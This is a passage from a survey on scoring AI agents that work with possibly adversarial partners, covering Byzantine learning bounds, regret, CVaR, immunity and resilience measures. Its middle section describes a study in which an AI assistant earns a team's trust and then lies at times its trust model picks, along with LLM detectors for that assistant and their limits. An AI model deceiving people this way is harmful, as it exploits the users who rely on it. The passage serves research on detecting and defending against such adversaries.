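*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) does not use a prior. A *Byzantine agent* is a team member that may act arbitrarily, through fault or malice, while appearing to work. In the paper's model, a fixed but unknown group of these agents sees the team's planned actions and can secretly replace their own. The learner sees the plan, the reward and the next state, but not the actions the Byzantine agents took. It keeps learning from one episode to the next, unlike a tested agent with a frozen policy.

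Sun and Wang prove that this information is not always enough to protect the team. They construct two one-step tasks in which the attacker behaves identically, so the learner sees the same results in both. The harm the attacker could have done by behaving differently varies between the tasks, and so does the safe plan. In at least one task, the learner's guaranteed return is on average at least 0.5 per episode below the best possible guarantee, on a scale from 0 to 1. This holds even if the learner knows which agent is compromised.

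Sun and Wang also give a learning method whose total shortfall has two parts. One grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so its average per episode shrinks towards zero. The other measures how much milder the observed attacks were than the worst possible ones. The method never identifies the compromised agents, and it depends on an optimisation step that they do not show how to compute efficiently.

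### An assistant that exploits trust

The attackers in these studies work against other programs, but *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested an adversary that builds trust with people. In the experiment, 75 university students in 25 teams of three played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, the players answered a question alone, saw the assistant's answer and discussed the options. Each player then divided influence points among the three players and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, and everyone then saw the correct answer.

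For ten rounds the assistant was helpful and answered correctly 75% of the time. In the remaining 15 rounds it chose when to lie. To simplify its planning, the researchers made it answer correctly whenever all three players were right and wrongly whenever all three were wrong. When it lied, it sided with the player who had been most accurate so far, if that player was wrong in the current round.

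To time its lies, the assistant predicted how each answer would affect the team's trust. The researchers tried two models of trust. One came from psychology and estimated trust from counts of past successes and failures:

expected trust = (1 + a × successes) / (2 + a × successes + b × failures)

a and b measure how strongly people react to each kind of outcome, and the model rescales the results so that each player's trust adds up to 1. The other model was a small neural network trained on the teams' behaviour, and its inputs included a summary of the last five rounds.

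The attacker that used the neural network significantly lowered the scores of its 13 teams (p < 0.01). The attacker that used the psychological model also appeared to lower the scores of its 12 teams, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attackers was significant (p < 0.05). Each team's baseline was its first ten rounds, so fatigue could explain part of any decline, but it would not easily explain why one attacker did more harm than the other.

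The players became suspicious. With the more effective attacker, they gave the assistant's answers fewer and fewer points, but the researchers conclude that this happened only after significant harm. The teams did not learn to favour their best player or discount their worst.

*Learning to Lie* also gave language models the records of these games and asked them to divide the points. The four models, all now old, did about as well as people overall, and the attack significantly lowered all their scores. The two reasoning models lost the most, partly because they had scored highest before the attack. Because the games were recorded, the attacker could not adapt to the models' choices.

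### Detecting the assistant from its record

Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, asked whether a language model could detect the hostile assistant using data from the same 25 games. The model read the players' chat, everyone's choices and the division of points, then labelled the assistant helpful or malicious. The assistant sent no messages, so the model had to judge it by its answers and the players' reactions.

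The tests used windows of ten, five and one rounds. Half the samples in the ten-round and five-round windows were malicious, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Observer | Ten rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69.4% | 50.0% (without written reasoning) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned | – | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | – |

Given only one round, every model without fine-tuning classified every sample as benign. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on 50 single rounds raised its detection rate from zero to 100%, but it also flagged 17.8% of benign rounds. If these errors were independent, an observer that acted on the first flag would misclassify a helpful assistant as adversarial within ten rounds 86% of the time. Waiting for three flags would reduce this to about 26%. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo found that a threshold of three worked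 best, with an accuracy of about 78%.

These figures are hard to judge because the paper is inconsistent about whether the observer saw the correct answers. The description of the data lists the correct answer as part of each sample, but a later passage in the same section describes the observer as deliberately restricted from seeing it. The prompt in the appendix includes a field for the correct option, which suggests that the models did see it.

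If they did, a much simpler method might have done better. The assistant was wrong in about 25% of its helpful rounds and attacked in 260 of the 375 later rounds, or 69%. If each attack was a wrong answer and attacks were equally likely in each of those later rounds, a rule that flags any assistant with at least five wrong answers in ten would be right about 93% of the time. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo report that simple heuristics do not easily identify the attacks, which is plausible for an observer without the correct answers but surprising for one that has them.

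Another problem with the longer windows is that all the helpful samples come from the first ten rounds of a game and all the malicious ones from the last 15. An observer could therefore tell the two apart by signs that a game was well under way, such as players already knowing each other's strengths. The ten-round test also has only 50 samples, so sampling error alone is about 11 percentage points either way.

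The models are several generations old, so their tendency to assume good behaviour may not carry over to current ones. A newer attacker might also be harder to catch. The one in these games was trying to keep the players' trust and had no reason to hide from an observer. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo say their method offers no guarantee against an adversary that optimises against the detector.

### From a correct belief to a good decision

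Newer models still have trouble acting on what they learn about a partner. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models 324 scenarios with partners that were unreliable but not hostile. In each, the model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a task, check the work, help the partner or take over. The rules stated how partners behaved and what everything cost, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step.

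The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios. The others ranged from 56.5% to 81.5%. Some reacted to evidence in the right direction but went too far. In one scenario, the cheapest option was to keep a basic contract if the partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract if it failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure.

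Models also bought tests of the partner when skipping them was the best choice. Sonnet did so in 29 of 32 such scenarios and Gemini in 26. Across all seven models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests would have had no value even if they were free, because no result could have improved a later decision.

Chu and Huang then gave the models the exact probabilities of each partner's hidden state in 24 of the scenarios, as a perfect detector would. This helped very little. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier errors but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones, so each gained only one correct decision overall. The difficulty for these models was largely in deciding how to act on a belief, which better detection alone would not solve.

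Even an agent that reasons perfectly has to decide how far to rely on a belief that may be wrong. Li, Handina and colleagues show the trade-off in matching pennies, a competitive game in which one player wins 1 point if two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A player who fully trusts a prediction of the opponent's choice gets the best possible result if the prediction is right, but can end up 2 points below it if the prediction is wrong. A player who ignores the prediction and chooses at random can fall 1 point short in either case. Mixing the two strategies gives results between these extremes, and no strategy can reduce the shortfall in one case without increasing it in the other.

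### Why detection accuracy is not success

A detector's accuracy depends heavily on how many partners are adversarial. If 5% are, a detector that labels every partner honest is 95% accurate but catches no adversaries. At the same 5% share, if a detector correctly classified 82% of adversaries and 82% of honest partners, roughly the best accuracy in the trivia study, only 19% of the partners it flagged would be adversaries. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agent does to a flagged partner and how much harm a false alarm does.

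Accuracy also doesn't measure how early an observer detects an adversary. The trivia attack lasted 15 rounds, so an observer that needed ten rounds of hostile behaviour would identify the assistant only after two-thirds of the attack. If an adversary saves its attack for a single decisive task, there may be nothing left to protect by the time the observer detects it.

An agent can sometimes limit the damage from an adversary without identifying it, as Sun and Wang's learner and the earlier example of keeping the high-stakes tasks show. A tester can use detection accuracy to help explain an agent's performance, but must score the agent on what the team achieved with each partner, including what it lost before the agent recognised the threat.

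## What counts as success with an adversarial partner?

A saboteur lowers the team's return whichever agent it works with, so a low return may be the best any agent could have achieved. To judge a single encounter, a tester therefore needs a standard to compare the return with. Researchers in robotics, game theory and distributed computing have proposed several, but each can make a poor agent look good or a good one look poor.

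Suppose two robots share a shift in a warehouse, and the team earns up to 100 points for correctly packed orders. A trusting agent fetches the goods and ships whatever its partner packs. A careful agent does the same but opens each box to check it. A solitary agent fetches and packs everything itself. The table shows each agent's score with a skilled honest partner and with a saboteur that does as much harm as it can. No agent could earn more than 40 points with this saboteur.

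| Agent | Return with honest partner | Return with saboteur | Share of best response's return with saboteur | Regret with saboteur | Loss caused by saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Careful | 80 | 30 | 0.75 | 10 | 50 |
| Solitary | 40 | 40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A tester who looked only at encounters with the saboteur would choose the solitary agent on every measure, even though that agent misses out on 60 of the 100 available points with an honest partner.

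### What the team's return hides

Even when every partner is honest, an agent's raw return is weak evidence of how well it works with others. At the RoboCup robot football competition, for example, organisers mix robots from different entrants into pickup teams and rank each robot by its average goal difference. MacAlpine and Stone (2017), in *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, suspected that this ranking mostly reflected individual skill. They built ten simulated players, two at each of five walking speeds. In each pair, one player left the ball to a closer teammate, while the other went for it anyway and got in the way of unfamiliar teammates.

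The ten players took part in 1,260 mixed games. The fastest of the poor teammates had an average goal difference of 0.109, ahead of three slower players that cooperated properly (0.087, 0.017 and −0.055). MacAlpine and Stone then estimated each player's skill from games between teams made up entirely of copies of one player, and subtracted it:

teamwork = goal difference in mixed teams − goal difference expected from skill

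On this score, all five good teammates ranked above all five poor ones. The correction is imperfect, because slower players tend to score higher. In a second experiment with a wider range of speeds, a slow player with poor teamwork outranked three faster players with good teamwork. MacAlpine and Stone fixed this by adding reference players with identical teamwork but different speeds, and comparing the other players with them.

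A team can also earn a high return when one partner does all the adapting. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) paired four published Overcooked agents with human players and counted how often one player's action made the other's possible. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the two actions are interdependent. The exchange counts as constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the cooks have not merely passed it back and forth.

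Reward and constructive exchanges were strongly correlated (r = 0.81) in a kitchen where neither cook could make soup alone, but weakly correlated (r = 0.19) in one where cooperation was optional. In the second kitchen, agents did not respond to between 70% and 98% of the exchanges that humans started. The agent with the highest average reward there, 76 points, took part in fewer than two constructive exchanges per game.

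Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward alone cannot measure cooperation when a task does not require it. But their measure of interdependence would be a poor replacement for reward in a test with saboteurs. An agent that accepts every onion its partner passes depends on that partner, and a hostile partner can exploit this.

### Comparing the return with the best response

ZSC-Eval divides an agent's return by the best response's return with the same partner, which partly accounts for how difficult the partner is. This share is misleading when even the best response earns almost nothing. An agent that earns 1 point when the best response earns 2 gets 0.5, while an agent that earns 160 of a possible 200 with an honest partner gets 0.8, although the first agent lost only 1 point and the second lost 40. If the best response earns zero, the share is undefined. Negative returns can also make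 it misleading. In ROTATE's sabotage game, a partner that ends the game immediately leaves every agent with −1, so every agent gets a perfect score of −1 / −1 = 1.

Regret avoids the division, and in the 2-point case it is 1. But in the sabotage game it is zero for every agent, so a tester should report such an encounter as uninformative rather than as a success, and record the loss separately.

Regret has another meaning in research on learning in games, where it often measures how much more the agent would have earned by repeating the best single action against the moves its opponent actually made. Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, explain why this is a poor guide when opponents react. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 4 and the other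 earns 0. Tit-for-Tat cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move. An agent that cooperates with it earns 3 per round, but if Tit-for-Tat's moves are held fixed, defecting would have earned 4. The only way to avoid this kind of regret is to defect every time, which earns about 1 per round. A tester should therefore compute the best response to the partner's policy, including its reactions, not to a recording of its moves.

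Some regret is unavoidable. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, describe two opponents in the prisoner's dilemma. One cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects forever. The other cooperates until the agent first cooperates, then defects forever. The agent can't tell them apart before its first move, and either move allows the best result against one opponent but rules it out against the other. If the agent starts by cooperating, it ends up with 1 per round against the second opponent, where it could have had 4 by always defecting. If it starts by defecting, it ends up with 1 per round against the first, where it could have had 3 by always cooperating.

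Powers and colleagues respond by judging the agent only against what it can still achieve after an initial period of exploration. This is fair to an agent that cannot know its partner in advance, but an adversary may do its worst damage during that period.

### A floor under the return

A tester can instead ask how badly any partner could make the agent do. The answer depends on the *threat model*, a statement of how many partners may be adversarial, what they know and what they can do. The agent's *guaranteed return* is the lowest expected return that any partner allowed by the threat model can force on it:

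G(π) = minimum of J(π, σ) over all allowed partners σ

The *security value* is the highest guaranteed return that any agent could have. If the warehouse saboteur is the worst partner allowed, the three agents' guaranteed returns are 0, 30 and 40, and the security value is 40. A single encounter cannot establish an agent's guaranteed return, because a different partner might do more harm, but it can show that the guaranteed return is lower than the agent's designer believed.

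A high floor is easy to achieve by never relying on anyone. Powers and Shoham therefore combined it with two other requirements. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, an agent must meet all three with probability at least 1 − δ once a repeated game has gone on long enough:

- *Targeted optimality*: with an opponent from a class that the designer has chosen, the agent's average payoff is at most ε below the best response's.
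- *Compatibility*: with a copy of itself, its average payoff is at most ε below the lowest it would get in any undominated Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium is undominated if no other is at least as good for both players and better for one.
- *Safety*: with any opponent at all, its average payoff is at most ε below the security value.

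If the chosen class is honest partners and ε is small, the trusting agent fails safety, the solitary agent fails targeted optimality, and the careful agent fails both by a smaller margin. An agent that checked the first few boxes and then either trusted its partner or packed alone might pass. Powers and Shoham's algorithm works similarly. It explores to find out what kind of opponent it has, settles on a strategy, and switches to the safest one whenever its average payoff drops too far below the security value.

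Powers and colleagues later extended the criteria to larger groups. They divide each group into players that use the algorithm, players from the chosen class, and players that may do anything, including collude. Whatever the unrestricted players do, the players that use the algorithm must do about as well as they could have guaranteed by acting together.

An agent can meet these criteria despite early losses because they concern long-run averages. For opponents that never adapt, the number of rounds in Powers and Shoham's theorem grows with the cube of 1/ε, where ε is the tolerance, so halving ε multiplies the number of rounds by eight. A 400-step Overcooked game may be too short for this. Testers who use these criteria for short encounters should count the total loss from the first step.

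A partner can also exploit an agent's insistence on a minimum payoff. In Chicken, two players each choose to dare or yield. If both dare, both get 0. If both yield, each gets 2. If only one dares, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. An agent can therefore guarantee itself 1 by yielding. Powers and colleagues point out that an opponent that knows the agent will secure this amount can dare every time and collect 4. This opponent is selfish rather than hostile, and the agent still gets its minimum, but few designers would call the outcome a success.

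### Limits on what honest members can lose

In a larger team, one hostile member may harm some honest members and leave others untouched. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, set a standard that applies to each honest member separately. A joint strategy is *t-immune* if no group of up to t players can make anyone outside the group worse off, whatever the group does. If u_i is member i's expected payoff and T is the deviating group, then for every i outside T:

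u_i(T does anything, the rest follow the plan) ≥ u_i(everyone follows the plan)

Immunity differs from *k-resilience*, which means that no member of a coalition of up to k players can gain if the coalition deviates. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) illustrates the difference with people at a bargaining table, where everyone gets the highest possible payoff if they all stay. No coalition can gain by leaving, but one person who leaves anyway can hurt the others. Resilience is enough when players care only about their own payoffs, but it does not protect against someone who wants to do harm.

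A strategy is *(k,t)-robust* if it is t-immune and stays k-resilient whatever the t arbitrary players do. The formula in the 2006 paper omits the immunity condition, although the text treats it as included. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) states the condition explicitly and also allows a tolerance. A strategy is ε-t-immune if each honest member loses less than ε, which formalizes "keep the loss below a stated limit".

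Exact immunity is demanding, and *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* notes that (k,t)-robust strategies do not exist in general. Where they do exist, the task often has some redundancy. Abraham and colleagues study secret sharing, in which each of n members holds one piece of a secret and any m pieces are enough to reconstruct it. One of their results requires

k + t < m ≤ n − 2k − 2t

With one self-interested member and one arbitrary member (k = t = 1), the smallest group that qualifies has seven members, any three of whom can reconstruct the secret. Even if two members send false pieces, the five true ones are enough to identify the secret. Two cooks who must both contribute to every soup have no such redundancy, so no useful policy for them could be immune to a hostile partner.

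A limit on losses only compares how a team does with an adversary to how it does when everyone is honest, so a team that always does badly can meet it. The solitary warehouse agent loses nothing to the saboteur, which makes it perfectly immune, but only because it does just as badly with an honest partner. The standard therefore needs a separate requirement for how well the team does when everyone is honest.

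The *price of malice* has the same limitation. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) introduced it to measure how much malicious players worsen the results of a group of selfish ones. It is the ratio of the group's worst equilibrium cost to its best achievable cost with b malicious players, divided by the same ratio with none. In the paper's example, computers on a grid choose whether to install anti-virus software at a cost of 1. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to all connected computers without protection, each of which loses L. The malicious computers falsely claim to have the software.

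Take 1,000 computers in ten columns of 100, with L = 10. Every second column has the software, so the virus cannot cross from one unprotected column to another. The 500 protected computers pay 1 each. Each unprotected computer has a 10% chance of losing 10, so it also expects to lose 1, and the total is 1,000. Now one computer in a protected column lies. It connects two unprotected columns into a block of 201 computers, and each of the 200 honest ones in the block now expects to lose 2.01. The total cost to honest computers becomes

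499 + 200 × 2.01 + 300 = 1,201

Three liars in three different protected columns connect four unprotected columns, and the cost rises to 497 + 400 × 4.03 + 100 = 2,209. This is more than double the cost with no liars, whereas one liar raises it by about 20%. A test with a single saboteur could therefore badly underestimate the harm that several could do.

This calculation assumes that the honest players do not know about the liars. Moscibroda and colleagues also consider players who know how many liars there are and prepare for the worst. These players may protect themselves more, which can leave the group better off than it would be without liars and bring the price of malice below 1. Moscibroda and colleagues call this the "fear factor". It depends on the group having been too selfish to begin with, so a team that already cooperates well has less to gain from fear.

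### Recovery after the attack

Another approach is to follow the team through time and ask how far it falls and how well it recovers. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, compare each indicator of the group's welfare with its level in an undisturbed run. Let t_d be the time of the disruption. F is the indicator's total from then until its lowest point, as a share of the undisturbed total, and R is the same share from the lowest point to the end of the recovery period. If these two phases last Δ_f and Δ_r, the score for the indicator is

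ρ = (t_d + F × Δ_f + R × Δ_r) / (t_d + Δ_f + Δ_r)

A score of 1 means that the group did as well as it would have done undisturbed. Complete recovery is not required.

In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) used the measure to compare groups of humans with groups of GPT-4 agents. The players harvested apples that grew back more slowly as fewer remained, and a tree disappeared for good once someone took its last apple. A bot harvested without restraint throughout each game, and up to three shocks removed more apples. The researchers combined scores for the number of apples, the number of trees, how equally the players consumed apples and how regularly they ate.

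Human groups were more resilient than the GPT-4 groups, which tended to use up all the apples. Communication helped the GPT-4 agents considerably and the humans only a little. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this gap is unlikely to hold for current models, but the method is still relevant. The 2024 study compared each group with its own undisturbed behaviour, but the 2025 study used one baseline for all groups, because the performance of a group that does badly in calm conditions has less room to fall. The same change would stop the solitary warehouse agent from looking perfect.

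The formula is less suitable for an adversary that waits, because it counts all the time before the disruption as full performance. Suppose a saboteur behaves well for 240 steps of a 250-step task, then reduces an indicator to zero for the last ten. The score for that indicator is 240 / 250 = 0.96. If the indicator is the number of apples left for the next group, the score is still 0.96 even though none are left.

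If recovery is measured from the moment the agent exposes the adversary, an agent that lets a saboteur ruin half the orders and then recovers well could outscore one that prevented the damage and had nothing to recover from. Like detection accuracy, recovery helps explain an agent's performance but cannot replace a count of what the team lost.

### Whose goal, and whose payoff?

Most of these standards assume that everyone knows who belongs to the group and what the group wants. Moscibroda and colleagues leave the malicious players' costs out of the total. They argue that these players could otherwise make the result look arbitrarily bad by increasing their own costs, and that there is no reason to care how the malicious players fare. This rule is easy to apply in a test because the tester knows which partner is the adversary.

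Without such a rule, a sensible defence can lower a score, as may have happened in the apple experiment. Equality, one of the four scores, fell slightly when players could communicate, and the researchers think this was because the players kept the bot away from the apples. Leaving the bot's share out of the equality index would remove the penalty.

But the bot may not have been an adversary at all. The researchers told the human players to collect as many apples as possible, which is roughly what the bot did. They chose sustainability and equality as the group's goals but told no player to pursue them. Another tester could regard the bot as a group member with a legitimate interest in eating now.

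Abraham and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty because immunity limits what honest members can lose when others depart from expected behavior, whether the cause is malice, a fault or an unusual preference. In their example, a self-interested user of a file-sharing network has no reason to share files, but some people share them anyway, perhaps because they enjoy it. These users depart from the designer's expectations without harming anyone.

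When honest members want different things, no test can determine whose goal should count, so the tester has to name the goal and the members whose payoffs matter before the test begins. Reporting each honest member's payoff separately is safer than reporting only their sum, since an agent could protect the sum by letting one member bear the whole loss.

The same decisions determine whether refusing to take part can be a success. Refusal can succeed if the agent does better by declining than it could by taking part. In the sabotage game, declining for 0 points would be better than the −1 that the saboteur imposes, but the rules would have to allow it and the tester would have to set its value in advance. Refusal can also harm others. In bargaining, an honest agent that leaves out of suspicion does the same damage as a malicious one. An agent that refuses every partner would satisfy many limits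 on losses, so a tester should give credit for refusing only if the agent also takes part when its partner is honest.

### A set of requirements or a single number

The warehouse agents show why a set of requirements is better than any one of these measures. Suppose the operator needs at least 75 points with an honest partner and at least 25 with a saboteur. Only the careful agent meets both requirements, although it doesn't come first in any column of the table. The trusting agent has the highest raw return with honest partners, and the solitary agent does best on every measure with the saboteur.

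There are still good arguments for a single number. Thresholds are partly arbitrary. An agent that earned 74 with an honest partner and 40 with the saboteur would fail the operator's test, while one that earned 75 and 25 would pass, although most operators would prefer the first. A long list of requirements also lets a developer emphasise the ones its agent meets. Learning algorithms usually need a single quantity to optimise.

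In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) ranked recorded games by the resilience score and learned a reward function that gives higher totals to the more resilient games. Agents trained on a mixture of this reward and their individual rewards exhausted the apples less often.

The resilience score combines its indicators with a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the weakest, so high values on the others are less likely to hide a serious failure. If three indicators are at 1 and the fourth is at 0.2, the ordinary mean is 0.8 but the harmonic mean is 0.5. But a group at 0.5 on all four indicators also scores 0.5, so an operator who cannot accept 0.2 on any indicator needs to see the individual values as well as the score.

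A test can combine the two approaches by first setting requirements and then using a single score to rank the agents that meet them. When partners may be adversarial, the requirements should include a minimum return with honest partners, a minimum return with any partner the threat model allows, and a limit on each honest member's total loss, counted from the first step.

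## How do average, tail, worst-case and regret scores rank agents differently?

After measuring an agent's return with each partner, a tester still has to combine the results into a score. Two testers with the same measurements can choose different agents if one averages over all partners and the other uses only the lowest return.

### Three agents and four scores

Suppose a tester has measured three agents: a trusting agent that relies fully on its partner, an adaptive agent that cooperates but withdraws when its partner's work goes wrong, and a solitary agent that does everything itself. Half the honest partners are skilled and half are low-skill. Returns can be negative because a saboteur may cause damage.

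| | Skilled partner | Low-skill partner | Adversarial partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting agent | 10 | 6 | −20 |
| Adaptive agent | 9 | 5.5 | −2 |
| Solitary agent | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Best response | 10 | 6 | 2 |

For simplicity, every encounter with the same kind of partner gives the same return. As before, J(π, σ) is the expected return of policy π with partner σ, and p is the adversary share. The tester can then compute four scores:

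- *Mean*: (1 − p) × (mean return with honest partners) + p × (return with adversarial partners)
- *CVaR*, or conditional value at risk: the mean return over the worst fraction α of encounters
- *Minimum*: the lowest J(π, σ) over all partners σ
- *Maximum regret*: the highest regret(π, σ) over all partners σ

Lower is better for maximum regret, and higher is better for the others.

| Score | Trusting | Adaptive | Solitary | Best agent |
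|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, p = 0 | 8 | 7.25 | 4 | Trusting |
| Mean, p = 5% | 6.6 | 6.79 | 3.9 | Adaptive |
| CVaR, p = 5%, α = 10% | −7 | 1.75 | 3 | Solitary |
| Minimum | −20 | −2 | 2 | Solitary |
| Maximum regret | 22 | 4 | 6 | Adaptive |

The trusting agent comes first only when there are no adversaries, which is what the usual tests of ad hoc teamwork assume.

### The mean depends on the mix of partners

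The mean scores are 8 − 28p for the trusting agent, 7.25 − 9.25p for the adaptive agent and 4 − 2p for the solitary agent. The trusting agent's mean falls fastest, and the adaptive agent overtakes it once p passes 4%, or one encounter in 25. The solitary agent has the best mean only when p is above about 45%.

A tester who takes a plain average over a pool of partners also chooses a value of p, perhaps unintentionally. With ten skilled and ten low-skill partners, the trusting agent ranks first. Adding one saboteur puts the adaptive agent first, and adding 17 instead puts the solitary agent first. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) shows the same problem with three agents that average 86, 85 and 84 over three tasks. Adding a near-copy of the third task makes the first and last agents swap places. Duplicating a task or partner does not change an agent's minimum score or maximum regret.

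Mean regret and mean return rank agents the same way over a fixed set of partners because, as *ROTATE* notes, the best response's return does not depend on the tested agent. The rankings can differ only when the tester uses the maximum or some other part of the distribution instead of the mean.

### CVaR and the worst encounters

CVaR focuses on bad encounters but still reflects how common they are. At p = 5%, the worst 10% of the trusting agent's encounters consist of all those with adversaries and an equal number with low-skill partners, so its CVaR is (−20 + 6) / 2 = −7.

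Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, give an exact definition for costs. For returns, it becomes

CVaR_α(π) = maximum over v of { v − (1/α) × E[max(v − J, 0)] }

Here J is the return in a random encounter and E is the average over encounters. For the trusting agent, the maximum is at v = 6, which gives 6 − 10 × 0.05 × 26 = −7, as before. At α = 100%, CVaR equals the mean. If α is no larger than p, the worst fraction α of encounters contains only adversaries, so CVaR equals the minimum.

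The choice of α can therefore decide the ranking. At p = 5%, the solitary agent has the highest CVaR when α is small, but the adaptive agent overtakes it once α exceeds about 18%. Reporting CVaR at only one α could hide this reversal.

CVaR also equals the agent's mean score under a pessimistic mix of partners. To find this mix, a tester may multiply the share of any kind of partner by up to 1/α, as long as the shares still add up to 100%, and chooses the mix that is worst for the agent. With α = 10%, the adversary share can rise from 5% to 50%, with low-skill partners making up the rest, so this CVaR scores the agent as if half its partners were adversaries. If the original pool contains only honest partners, the adversary share stays at zero, and CVaR doesn't measure how the agent performs with adversaries.

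Chow and colleagues extend this equivalence to changes during an episode. An imaginary opponent may multiply the probability of bad events by some factor at each step, but the product of these factors cannot exceed 1/α. With α = 10%, the limit is 10, so the opponent could double the probability of a bad event at three steps (2 × 2 × 2 = 8) but not at four (16). This models a run of bad luck better than a saboteur, who may be free to do harm at every step.

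*Value at risk* can miss adversaries entirely. It is the return at the boundary of the worst fraction, so returns beyond that boundary don't affect it. At p = 5% and α = 10%, the boundary falls among the low-skill partners. The three agents score 6, 5.5 and 4, and the trusting agent ranks first despite its −20. Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, use both value at risk and CVaR to choose sequences of AI agents for a task, such as flying a drone through several rooms. Their algorithm mainly minimises value at risk, which suits a limit on how often something goes wrong. CVaR is safer when the harm beyond that limit also matters.

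Agents can have the same CVaR but score differently outside the tail. An agent that matched the solitary agent's scores except for earning 7 with skilled partners would also have a CVaR of 3 at α = 10%, because the worst tenth contains no skilled partners. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) proposes choosing the policy with the best mean among those with the best CVaR.

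### The minimum and hopeless partners

A tester who knows nothing about p can use a score that does not depend on it. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) traces the available rules from decision theory to Laplace, who treated all cases as equally likely; Wald, who chose the option with the best minimum (*maximin*); and Savage, who chose the option with the lowest maximum regret (*minimax regret*).

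Ranking by the minimum score puts the solitary agent first, however much it gives up with honest partners. Even if it earned 2.1 with every honest partner, it would still rank first. Ranking this way makes sense only if the worst case is intolerable or very common.

The minimum also depends only on the worst partner in the test. Suppose the tester adds a partner that wrecks the task at once, so that every agent earns −25. All three agents now have a minimum of −25, so the minimum can no longer rank them. Their regret with this partner is zero, as in the sabotage game, so their maximum regrets are still 22, 4 and 6.

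Dennis and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained agents to navigate mazes. When they rewarded an adversary for lowering the agent's return, it had an incentive to build mazes with unreachable goals. When they instead rewarded it for regret, which they estimated by training a second agent on the same mazes, it got no reward for impossible mazes.

Even a fixed pool without hopeless partners may not include the partner that is worst for a given agent. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports both an agent's average return against a set of programs and its loss to the program in the set that beats it most heavily. On average, that loss was only about 75% of the agent's loss to an opponent trained specifically to exploit it. An agent's lowest score across a fixed pool can therefore make it look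 safer than it is.

### What maximum regret rewards

Maximum regret penalises both kinds of mistake. The trusting agent loses 22 points by trusting a saboteur, and the solitary agent loses 6 by refusing a skilled partner's help. The adaptive agent is never more than 4 points below the best response, although it is not the best agent with any of the three partners.

Dennis and colleagues prove that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, a policy chosen by minimax regret will too. The proof requires the gap between success and failure scores to be larger than the differences within each group, as when successes are worth 9 to 10 points and failures 0 to 1. It also assumes that a single policy can succeed in all these cases, which may not be true if an agent has to identify its partner first.

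*ROTATE* gives a simple case in which every agent has some regret with at least one possible teammate. Two agents each fetch one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they choose different ones. If one possible teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second, no policy is optimal with both.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that unavoidable regret can dominate the score. The agent faces two T-shaped mazes that it cannot tell apart, with the goal on a different side in each. The reward is 1 for finding the goal and −1 for failing, so guessing gives an average regret of 1. In ordinary mazes the reward for finding the goal is 0.9, so the agent's regret there can never exceed 0.9. A training process that selects mazes for the highest regret therefore keeps choosing the T-shaped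 ones, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

A test has the same weakness. An agent that earned 6, 2 and −2 with the three kinds of partner would have a regret of 4 with each. It would tie with the adaptive agent on maximum regret, even though it does 3 points worse with skilled partners and 3.5 worse with low-skill ones. Beukman and colleagues address the weakness by keeping the agent's behaviour in the highest-regret cases, then minimising the maximum regret over the remaining cases, and repeating this until none are left. A tester can similarly break ties by comparing the next-highest regrets, which are 1 for the adaptive agent and 4 for the other.

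Maximum regret also depends on how well the tester has estimated the best response. If further training raised the best known score with the saboteur from 2 to 5, the adaptive agent's maximum regret would rise from 4 to 7. The solitary agent's would stay at 6, because its highest regret is with skilled partners. The solitary agent would then rank above the adaptive agent, even though neither had changed.

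### Worst-case priors over partners

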